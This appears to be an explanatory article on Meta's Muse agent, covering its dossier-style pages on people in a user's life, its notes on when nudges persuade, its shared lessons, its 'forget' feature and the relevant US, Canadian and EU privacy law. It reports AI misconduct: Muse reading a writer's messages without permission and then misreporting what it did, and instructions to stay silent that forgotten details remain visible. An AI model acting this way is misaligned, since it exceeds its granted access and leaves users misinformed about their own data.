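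The latest total is more than 10 million accounts, which Veiga reported on 21 October. It includes anyone who tried Muse once and gave up. *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (Manga, 2026) reported in November that Muse had since launched in the UK, and Meta announced its release in the EU on 7 December.

### A page for every person

In October 2026, TIME and WIRED reported on the internal instructions that Meta gives Muse. Users can open many of the instruction files, and the notes that Muse writes, in Muse's file browser. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote that the company wanted people to be able to "explore the internals of the system".

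Meta instructs Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life", according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's findings. Each page is a text record that other people can't look up. The instructions cover family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and people the user follows, and a process updates the pages every hour. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that the pages cover people who appear in the user's chats, or in messages and emails that Muse has read.

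A page may start out nearly empty and fill up over time under six headings. For example, Muse might keep a page like this on the vegan sister who was coming to lunch on Saturday:

| Heading | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | Lives in Denver. Works as a nurse. Vegan. Birthday is 14 May. |
| History | Went to Portugal with the user in 2024. Argued with the user about their father's care in March, since resolved. |
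| The relationship | Close. They talk most Sundays. She seems to want more help with their father. |
| In common | Hiking and cooking. |
| Open Threads | Moving to a new apartment in November. |
| Strengthening | Ask how the move went. Offer to call their father this week. |

*The headings come from Muse's instructions, as Tech Times UK reports them. The entries are invented.*

The facts on this page could easily be in the user's address book, but the entry about the relationship is a judgment about what the sister wants. Muse is instructed to record such judgments, covering how close two people are, what their relationship is built on, how they act with each other and what the relationship appears to need. TIME found that the pages also cover disputes and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group.

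Meta tells Muse to rely on the available evidence and to leave a page blank rather than invent details. This sensible rule doesn't prevent Muse from drawing mistaken inferences from real evidence. Muse might read three irritated emails between two sisters about their father and conclude that their relationship is tense, when they had made up by phone that evening. Muse also gets much of its evidence from the user, whose account of an argument may be unfair.

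A page like this could still be helpful. It might remind a user with a demanding job to call the sister and ask about the move, which both of them might appreciate. Eli Tan of the New York Times called Muse the "most useful AI app I had ever used", as Tech Times UK noted. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who shared the instructions with WIRED, said of their purpose, "they're trying to know you like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy."

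### Notes on what moves the user

Muse also keeps notes on its user. TIME found that Muse analyzes the day's conversations each night and tries to infer the person's goals, including ones they "have not said out loud". It also records which kinds of prompts work best on them. One example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

That note could help someone who wants to exercise more but ignores reminders during the working day. It could also help sell them something, because it identifies a time when they are easier to persuade. The user could tell whether the note was being used in their interest only if they knew what Muse was nudging them to do.

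Meta says it doesn't share people's Muse conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its ad systems. This is a much stronger promise than it makes for Meta AI, whose chats help determine which ads people see. But Meta could still profit if Muse persuades people to buy things. According to Reece, Zuckerberg said at Meta Connect, the company's annual conference, that Meta expects to profit from Muse over time "by taking a small fee from transactions". Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that he also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do.

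Reece thinks transaction fees could avoid some of the harm that ads do, since a company that sells ads wants people to keep scrolling. But a company that charges transaction fees has an incentive to get people to buy more. In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, cautioned that the word "agent" may mislead people into thinking the software has a duty to act in their best interest. This doesn't show that Muse pushes people to spend money, but the promise about ads leaves open whether it does.

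The promise may also cover less than people expect. If Muse buys a tent from an online shop, the shop could report the sale to Meta as it would any other order. Meta didn't say in its launch post whether it would treat such a purchase differently.

Meta also designed Muse to feel less like software. Users can name their agent, give it an avatar and change how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Under the instructions TIME reviewed, Muse should notice inside jokes and other shared context that makes "the relationship feel continuous", and should never refer to itself as "AI" in voice mode. People may well confide more in an agent that behaves like a friend, which would give it more to record.

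### Lessons shared between machines

Meta says each virtual machine is isolated so that no one else's agent can reach it. But TIME found an instruction that agents on many machines "teach each other through shared lessons". Before an agent shares a lesson, for example about when nudges are most persuasive, it has to remove the user's name and other identifying information.

A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company de-identifies these lessons and uses them to improve the product as a whole, and that individual machines don't share them directly. This is compatible with the instruction if the lessons go to Meta first and reach other agents later in an update. Nobody else's Muse could then access the user's files, but something learned from those files would still leave the machine.

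The privacy risk depends on how general the lessons are. A lesson such as "People answer short reminders more often in the evening" reveals nothing about any particular person. "A nurse who moved to Denver after a custody dispute responds to reminders about her father" doesn't name the nurse, but her colleagues might recognize her. A language model has to tell these cases apart, and Meta has not said how often the model gets them wrong.

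Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI models. The launch post doesn't mention shared lessons, so it is unclear whether opting out also stops them.

### What happens in practice?

TIME and WIRED based their findings mainly on instructions, and an agent doesn't always follow its instructions. Muse might skip an hourly update, keep no page on someone the user mentions once a year, or file a fact about one friend under another's name. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants Muse to do, but weaker evidence of what a typical user's files contain.

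| What the instructions call for | Meta's reply | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly updates to pages on the user and people they know | Did not dispute this, and said Muse remembers information about others "that you choose to share" | How full and accurate the pages are in ordinary accounts |
| Nightly analysis, with notes on which nudges work | Did not dispute this | Whether the notes change what people do |
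| Lessons shared after removing names | Meta de-identifies the lessons and uses them to improve the product | How often identifying details remain |
| Silence about messages that remain after a request to forget | Users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things | How often Muse withholds this from users, and whether it saves the detail again |

*Findings from TIME and WIRED in October 2026, with Meta's replies to TIME.*

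Meta's reply makes it much more likely that Muse works broadly as the instructions describe. Meta did not call the instructions outdated or experimental, and it confirmed that Muse stores information about people other than the user.

Users can check the rest by opening or exporting the files that contain their pages. Rather than reread the instructions, a researcher could learn far more by asking a few hundred volunteers to count their pages, mark the errors and note how many of the people on them don't use Muse.

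TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Muse went through a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. One person's experience doesn't show how common this is. If the report is accurate, it weakens Meta's assurance that people choose how much access their agent gets, because users can't limit access they don't know about.

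### People who never used Muse

Meta's reply to TIME relies on the user choosing to share information about others. A user who tells Muse about a friend's nut allergy does make that choice, and the friend would probably approve. This description fits a connected inbox much less well, because the user decides once to connect their email, and Muse may then read thousands of messages that other people wrote.

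Suppose the user's sister emails that she has lost her job and asks the user not to tell their father. She expects the user to read the email and may realize that an email company stores it. She has no reason to expect an agent to add the job loss to a page about her, next to her birthday and an assessment of what she needs from her family. The agent can do this even if she doesn't have a Meta account.

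Muse keeps notes on people more systematically than a human assistant who remembers a client's family. Meta instructs it to cover everyone in the user's life, return to the task every hour and combine details from separate conversations. A friend who hears about the sister's job in June and her apartment in October may never connect the two. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warned that AI systems can piece together information from different sources and draw inferences. She said that right and wrong inferences are both concerning, for different reasons.

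A rough calculation shows how many people this could affect. Ten million accounts is about 2.6% of the population of the United States and Canada. If 50 people know someone well enough to mention them in chats or emails, and Muse accounts are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the 50 has an account is:

1 − (1 − 0.026)^50 ≈ 73%

If we count only the 4 million weekly users, the chance falls to about 41%. Both figures are probably too high, because Muse users are likely to know each other, and some will never mention the person or connect their email. Even so, many people who have never opened Muse could plausibly have a page in someone else's account by now.

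*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points out that these people can't opt out. The sister can't open the page or correct a mistake in it, and she can't find out that it exists unless the user tells her. Her best option is to ask the user to delete it.

If her employer and a former partner also use Muse, each of their agents may keep its own page on her, on a separate machine. Meta says no agent can read another's pages, which gives her some protection. The former partner's Muse shouldn't be able to find her new address in her sister's files. But separate records are also harder to remove, because she would have to ask each of these people to delete a page, including people she no longer speaks to.

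Meta could reduce the problem by limiting pages to facts that the user has typed in or approved, such as an allergy or a birthday, and leaving out judgments about the relationship. Muse would then be worse at suggesting how to repair a friendship, but it could still plan a menu for a dinner party.

### When a user asks Muse to forget

Meta promises in its launch post that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the message where the user shared the detail. Muse's instructions appear to tell it not to point out that the original messages may still be visible. They include the line "do not frame that as something Muse failed to erase."

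Part of this has an innocent explanation. Muse works like a messaging app, where people expect old messages to stay on the screen, and forgetting a fact is separate from deleting a chat. A user who asks Muse to stop suggesting restaurants near an old office may not care that the old message is still there. Meta may also have wanted to avoid giving a long technical explanation after every simple request.

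That would justify a short reply, but not leaving out the one fact that a user with a serious reason to delete something needs to know. The Meta AI app at least warned Fowler that the original chat remained usable after he deleted a memory. A Muse user who gets no such warning may never think to delete the message too.

A user's sister might tell them in confidence that she is pregnant. On Monday, the user mentions it to Muse while asking for gift ideas, and on Tuesday they tell Muse to forget it. By then, under its instructions, Muse would have had about 24 hourly updates and one nightly analysis in which it could use the detail. The sister's page could list the pregnancy under Facts, the due date under Open Threads, and a suggestion to ask how she is feeling under Strengthening. Muse would have to find all of these entries to forget the pregnancy.

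Monday's message may still be in the chat, so Muse could learn about the pregnancy again if a later update rereads old messages. It could also learn about it from an email from the sister. Neither TIME's findings nor Meta's reply shows whether Muse has a safeguard against this, such as a list of subjects it must not save again, which would itself have to contain some record of the pregnancy.

This user should therefore check the files as well as Muse's answer. They can search for the sister's name, delete any entries that remain and remove Monday's message if the app allows it. They can also disconnect their email if they don't need Muse to read it. These steps take some confidence with files, and TIME noted that it isn't clear whether most users know the files are there.

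Testing how well Muse forgets would be easy. A tester could tell it an invented fact, ask it to forget the fact an hour later, and then check the files and question the agent over the following week. Jarin and colleagues ran a similar test on five other assistants, but they finished before Meta released Muse.

### The planned encrypted version

When Meta launched Muse, it said it would introduce a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, later in 2026. This version would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Meta says it could not then read the contents, which implies that it has the technical means to read them now.

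TIME reported on 6 October that the encrypted version was not yet available. It is unclear whether Meta has released it since. Meta's own deadline is the end of December.

Encryption would deal with some of the most serious risks. Meta's employees couldn't browse a user's files, and Meta couldn't hand over readable files to anyone who demanded them. A thief who copied the stored data couldn't read it without the key. Users would no longer have only Meta's word that it keeps the data away from its ad systems, though they would still need a way to verify that the encryption works as described.

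Storing this much personal information in one place raises security concerns. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes 404 Media's report that, shortly before the launch, Meta hurriedly fixed a flaw that could have let Muse users break into an underlying Meta database. Wilkins noted that it wasn't clear whether the database included the pages on friends and family. An employee also told 404 Media that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable, though this is one person's account of what colleagues believe.

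Encryption protects files from outsiders, but Muse has to read the user's data to work, so it could still keep the same pages and make the same mistakes inside the encrypted machine. Someone who picked up the user's unlocked phone could still ask Muse about the sister. Anything Muse sends out, such as an email or an order, would leave the machine in a form the recipient can read. The shared lessons could too, unless Meta stops collecting them from encrypted machines.

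The sister would gain some protection from a breach at Meta. But there would still be a page about her that she never agreed to, and she would be even less likely to get it removed without the user's help, because Meta couldn't open the file to delete her name.

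## Which laws apply, and why did it start in the US and Canada?

Meta gave no reason for starting memory and personalization in the United States and Canada, so any legal explanation is an inference. Its January 2025 post only names the two countries, and its later announcements about data use don't explain the choice either.

The usual inference is that Meta avoided places with strict privacy laws. Social Media Today suggested at the time that regulators might object, particularly in Europe. The inference fits the EU fairly well, though only indirectly. Meta AI did not reach the EU until March 2025, so in January Meta had no assistant there to add memory to. ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) reported that Ireland's data protection authority had stopped the release in June 2024 because Meta wanted to train its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram data. Meta blamed the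 delay partly on a "complex legislative system".

A search for the fewest rules does not fully explain why Meta started in the US and Canada. Canada has had a general privacy law for private companies since the early 2000s. India's general data protection law was not yet in force, and Meta AI had been available there since mid-2024, so if Meta had simply looked for the fewest rules, India should have come before Canada.

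Business reasons better explain why Meta started in the US and Canada. Meta reports the two countries as one region in its accounts, and that region is by far its most lucrative. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta earned about $68 per Facebook user there, compared with about $23 in Europe. Meta also said in January 2025 that it regularly introduces features to find out what works, and a company can run such trials most easily in a market it knows well. Most likely, Meta left out the EU because of legal trouble and chose which of the remaining countries came first based on commercial convenience.

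### What US law requires

Congress has never passed a general privacy law for companies. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as the medical records that doctors and insurers keep, or the data that online services collect from children under 13. Neither protection covers an adult who tells Meta AI about a diabetes diagnosis, because Meta isn't their doctor or insurer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, covers part of the gap by enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Neither test generally requires a company to ask permission before using data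 in a new way. A company that accurately describes the new use in advance has done much of what Section 5 requires.

Meta has further obligations under an FTC order that took effect in April 2020. The order was part of a 2019 settlement in which Meta agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 35 other groups summarized the order's terms in *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). Meta must assess the privacy risks of each new or modified product or practice, document its safeguards, and have an independent assessor examine its privacy program every two years. It also may not misrepresent the extent to which it keeps information private.

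Memory and activity-based personalization were surely new practices in January 2025, so Meta should have a written risk assessment for each. If Meta violates the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which it usually can't do for a first violation of Section 5. But these requirements are mostly procedural, and they don't forbid an assistant from using someone's reels as long as Meta has examined the risks and responded to them.

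Some states go further. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see the data a company has about them, correct it, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see data extends to inferences, so a Californian could ask Meta whether it has listed them as a country music fan. The right to delete covers only data that a company collected from the person, so Meta could argue that it doesn't have to delete inferences because it produced them itself.

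California also limits companies to uses of data that are reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. This brings California's law closer to Europe's. But Californians can sue under the law only after certain data breaches, and otherwise have to rely on the attorney general and the state's privacy agency to enforce it. Around twenty states have general privacy laws, most of them weaker than California's.

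### Canada's consent rule and Quebec's stricter one

Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, generally requires a person's knowledge and consent before a company collects, uses or discloses their data. To use the data for a new purpose, the company has to identify that purpose and get consent for it. Consent is valid only if the company could reasonably expect people to understand what they were agreeing to. Consent can be implied when the data isn't sensitive and people would expect the use.

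Meta AI might suggest a concert to a parent in Calgary because the parent watches country music reels on Instagram and has entered a home town on Facebook. Meta could argue that the parent accepted its privacy policy, that musical taste isn't sensitive, and that Instagram has long recommended things based on what people watch. The parent could reply that nobody who filled in a Facebook profile in 2012 was thinking of a chatbot, and that Meta offered no way to refuse.

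Meta's argument is reasonably good for a concert, but it would be much weaker if the reels were about living with cancer, because sensitive data generally calls for express consent.

The federal law is weak on enforcement. Canada's privacy commissioner can investigate and make recommendations, but can't fine a company and has to ask the Federal Court for a binding order. Meta still had reason to take the law seriously. In September 2024, four months before the announcement, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that Facebook had failed to get meaningful consent before sharing users' data with outside apps, including one that passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Meta then sought to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada.

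Quebec has its own, stricter law. A company must tell people before it uses technology to profile them, which includes analyzing their interests or behavior. It must also explain how to turn the profiling on, which means profiling has to be off by default. Fines can reach C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Inferring from someone's viewing that they love country music looks very much like profiling in this sense. Yet Meta announced the feature for Canada without mentioning an exception for Quebec or a step to turn personalization on. It may have handled Quebec differently without saying so, or it may believe people had already given the necessary consent. It is unclear whether the federal commissioner or Quebec's regulator has looked into this. If Meta's main aim had been to avoid strict privacy laws, it would have had good reason to leave Quebec out.

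### One answer under EU law

If the parent lived in Lyon instead and Meta AI used the same two kinds of data to suggest a concert, two EU laws would apply to the suggestion.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must specify why it collects personal data and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on how closely it is linked to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and how the new use might affect the person. Instagram records what people watch partly to choose more videos for them, and using that record to recommend a concert is not so different. Using a parent's home town this way is harder to justify if they entered it so that old friends could find them.

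Meta also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR lists. Three could plausibly apply:

- **Contract:** Meta needs the data to provide the service the person signed up for. The EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on this ground in July 2023, in a case about Meta's combination of data from Facebook, its other services and outside websites. It thought that personalized content did not appear necessary for a social network, since Meta could offer an equivalent without it.
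- **Legitimate interests:** Meta's interest in using the data outweighs the effect on the user. This ground doesn't require permission, but people have a right to object.
- **Consent:** The parent actively agrees to this use, knows what it involves and can withdraw later.

The lack of an opt-out in January 2025 would have been a serious problem in the EU under either of the last two grounds, because people must be able to withdraw consent or object. Meta could have argued that the feature was part of its contract with users, but the court's ruling made that argument risky. Using data about some reels would be even harder to justify, because data that reveals a person's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation usually requires explicit consent, and a run of videos about chemotherapy could easily reveal an illness.

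The Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds a rule for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must give users a specific choice and get their consent before it combines personal data from one of its "core platform services" with data from its other services, or uses data from a core service in another service that it provides separately. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, has designated Facebook and Instagram as separate core services, along with WhatsApp, Messenger and Meta's advertising service.

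The suggestion for the family in Lyon combines a Facebook home town with Instagram viewing, so Meta needs consent for it whether Meta AI counts as part of the two apps or as a separate service. The classification would matter if the parent asked the question on Instagram and the answer drew only on Instagram reels. Meta would then need DMA consent only if the assistant were a separate service. In a summary of its DMA compliance report, Meta (2026) listed Facebook Gaming Play and Facebook Dating as its "other services" but did not list Meta AI.

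Meta says people consent to combining their data when they add their Facebook and Instagram accounts to the same Accounts Center, and withhold consent when they keep the accounts separate. This may not be enough for an assistant, because consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed. Meta describes the benefits of linking as, for example, posting to both apps at once and matching profile photos. A parent who linked accounts in 2023 to share holiday pictures is unlikely to have expected a chatbot to recommend concerts as a result. Meta could reply that its choice screens cover the combined use of data in general, whatever the product.

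If the parent has kept the accounts separate, the assistant can still help by asking where the family lives and what music they like, which would take perhaps ten seconds longer.

### The regions Meta left out

Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the December 2025 change, which let chats with its AI affect feeds and ads. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the exclusion applied "at least initially". Meta said only that it was making the change in most regions and hoped to offer it everywhere soon. Meta excluded more places from the July 2026 change, which brought purchases and other outside activity into AI answers. According to Neowin, a Meta spokesperson listed Europe, the UK, Brazil, Thailand, South Africa, Turkey, South Korea, Ecuador, Nigeria and Kenya.

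| Feature | Where Meta introduced it | Where Meta left it out at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, and personalization from account and activity | US and Canada, January 2025 | All other countries; how far Meta has since extended it is unclear |
| Chats used for feeds and ads | Most regions, December 2025 | EU, UK and South Korea |
| Outside businesses' data used for feeds and AI answers | US and some other countries, from July 2026 | Europe, UK, Brazil, Thailand, South Africa, Turkey, South Korea, Ecuador, Nigeria and Kenya |
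| Muse | US and Canada, September 2026; UK, November 2026; EU, December 2026 | Most other countries |

*Availability by region, as of December 2026.*

eMarketer, a market research firm, attributed the December exclusions to stricter privacy laws. That is much more convincing here than as an explanation for the original launch. The DMA can't be the whole reason, since it doesn't apply in the UK or South Korea. But the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and South Korea also has a demanding privacy law. Its regulator fined Meta about 21.6 billion won in November 2024 for collecting sensitive data, such as users' religion and political views, without a proper legal basis.

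The July list is harder to explain by law alone. Brazil, Thailand, South Africa, Turkey, Ecuador, Nigeria and Kenya all have general data protection laws, but they had the same laws in December, when Meta apparently began using chats for ads there.

The type of data may be one reason. People who type a question to Meta AI know they are using a Meta product, but someone who buys a tent from a shop may not know that Meta is involved. Past penalties may also have made Meta cautious. Turkey's competition authority fined the company in 2022 for combining data across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined it $220 million in 2024, partly over Meta's use of Nigerians' data.

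Canada isn't on either list of exclusions, although Meta named only the US when it announced the July change.

### Muse in the European Union

Meta launched its first AI assistants in the US in September 2023 and took about 18 months to bring Meta AI to the EU. Its agent Muse took three months, with launches in Canada and the UK in between, according to Vegvari (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*. Muse was the first AI agent from a Big Tech company in the UK, and regulators would be watching it closely, according to Clifton (2026) in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*.

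This fits poorly with the theory that European law keeps out the products that use the most personal data, because Muse can read a person's email and keeps much fuller records than Meta AI. Part of the explanation may be that Muse users choose which accounts to connect and can often limit what Muse may do with them. That is closer to consent in the European sense than having a feature start using years of Facebook and Instagram activity by default.

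Meta's announcement describes few differences between the EU and US versions of Muse. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that only adults can use the EU version and that Meta plans to add it to its glasses in the coming months. Meta makes the same promise as in the US to keep Muse data away from its ad systems. The company says it will work with local partners but doesn't name them. Schock's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta has also not published a list of countries or subscription prices.

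The setting that allows Meta to train its models on Muse conversations is on by default. GeekRadar notes that turning it off also stops Meta from using earlier conversations in future development. Meta says it doesn't train on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages.

A setting that is on by default can't count as consent under the GDPR, which requires an active choice. Meta is therefore probably relying on its legitimate interests and offering the setting as a way to object. A German court accepted this approach in May 2025, when it allowed Meta to train AI on Europeans' public posts unless they objected. Using private conversations with an agent is harder to justify, since people expect strangers to read their public posts but not those conversations.

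The European Commission did not have to approve the launch. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 30 November that Meta had informed it of the plan, and Vegvari notes that Muse is not a designated core platform service under the DMA. Instagram is a designated service, however, so Meta still needs consent to use Instagram data in Muse. Whether Muse can lawfully search someone's saved reels for a recipe therefore depends on whether connecting the account gave Meta that consent.

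EU law also gives some rights to people who don't use Muse but have a page in someone else's account. The GDPR largely exempts individuals who keep notes for purely personal reasons, but not companies that provide the means to do so. A user's sister could therefore ask Meta for a copy of her page, or ask it to erase the page. Meta might answer that the user controls the page and that Meta only stores the file. That would be hard to argue because Meta wrote the instructions for Muse to create such pages, but regulators or courts would have to decide.

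### Complaints and regulators' actions

Most of the known actions concern AI training or ads, and none of those below challenges the memory feature of January 2025.

| Action | Subject | Meta's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish data protection authority, June 2024 | Training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram data | Delayed Meta AI in the EU | Meta AI launched there in March 2025 |
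| European Commission, April 2025 | Consent to combining data for ads under the DMA | Disagreed with the decision and appealed | €200 million fine; new ad choices since January 2026; outcome of the appeal unclear |
| German court case, May 2025 | Training AI on public posts | Defended its plan | The court let Meta proceed |
| Letter from 36 groups to the FTC, October 2025 | Using AI chats for feeds and ads | No direct reply known; Meta points to its ad controls and its limits on sensitive topics | The change took effect as planned; any FTC response is unclear |

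*Main actions that bear on Meta AI's use of personal data.*

The Commission's decision concerned ads, but it is also relevant to the assistant. Meta had offered Europeans a choice between a paid subscription without ads and a service with ads based on combined data. The Commission found that this didn't give people the choice the DMA requires. In December 2025, it announced that Meta would let users share less data and see less personalized ads, according to Bloomberg's *EU Says Meta to Give Users Choice on Personalized Ads Under DMA* (2025). If Meta brings activity-based answers to the EU, the Commission could well expect a similar choice for the assistant.

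The Commission also opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's AI policy for WhatsApp in December 2025 (Naidu, 2026, *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*). The case concerns whether Meta shut out rival AI providers and does not address what its assistant remembers.

The letter to the FTC comes closest to a complaint about the features themselves. The 36 groups asked the agency to suspend the December change, investigate it under Section 5 and disclose whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessment. They also asked the agency to complete the changes to the 2020 order that it had proposed in 2023 and then put on hold. Those changes would stop Meta from making money from minors' data, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as security.

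The groups' strongest argument is based on the FTC order. Using conversations to target ads is plainly a new practice, so the order required Meta to assess the risks and entitles the FTC to see that assessment. The groups can't show that Meta skipped the assessment, but they have good reason to ask whether it did.

The charge of deception is weaker. EPIC and the other groups point out that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 and disclosed the use of chats for ads only two years later, in one short sentence of an email. But the sentence was fairly clear, and Meta began notifying people ten weeks before the change. The groups' objection might be stronger if Meta had used earlier conversations, but according to Fortune, it excluded those from before 16 December.

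Whether the practice is unfair depends largely on whether people can reasonably avoid it. Meta can argue that nobody has to talk to Meta AI. The groups can reply that Meta has put the assistant in the search bars of apps people already depend on, and that its users can't opt out of having their chats affect ads. They want the FTC to treat conversations as sensitive data and require opt-in consent from adults, which would be close to the European approach.

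Meta made the change on 16 December 2025 as planned, so the groups did not get the suspension they wanted. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it could be examining the practice without having announced it. A month before the letter, it opened a broader inquiry into AI chatbots that act as companions, and Meta was one of the companies it questioned.
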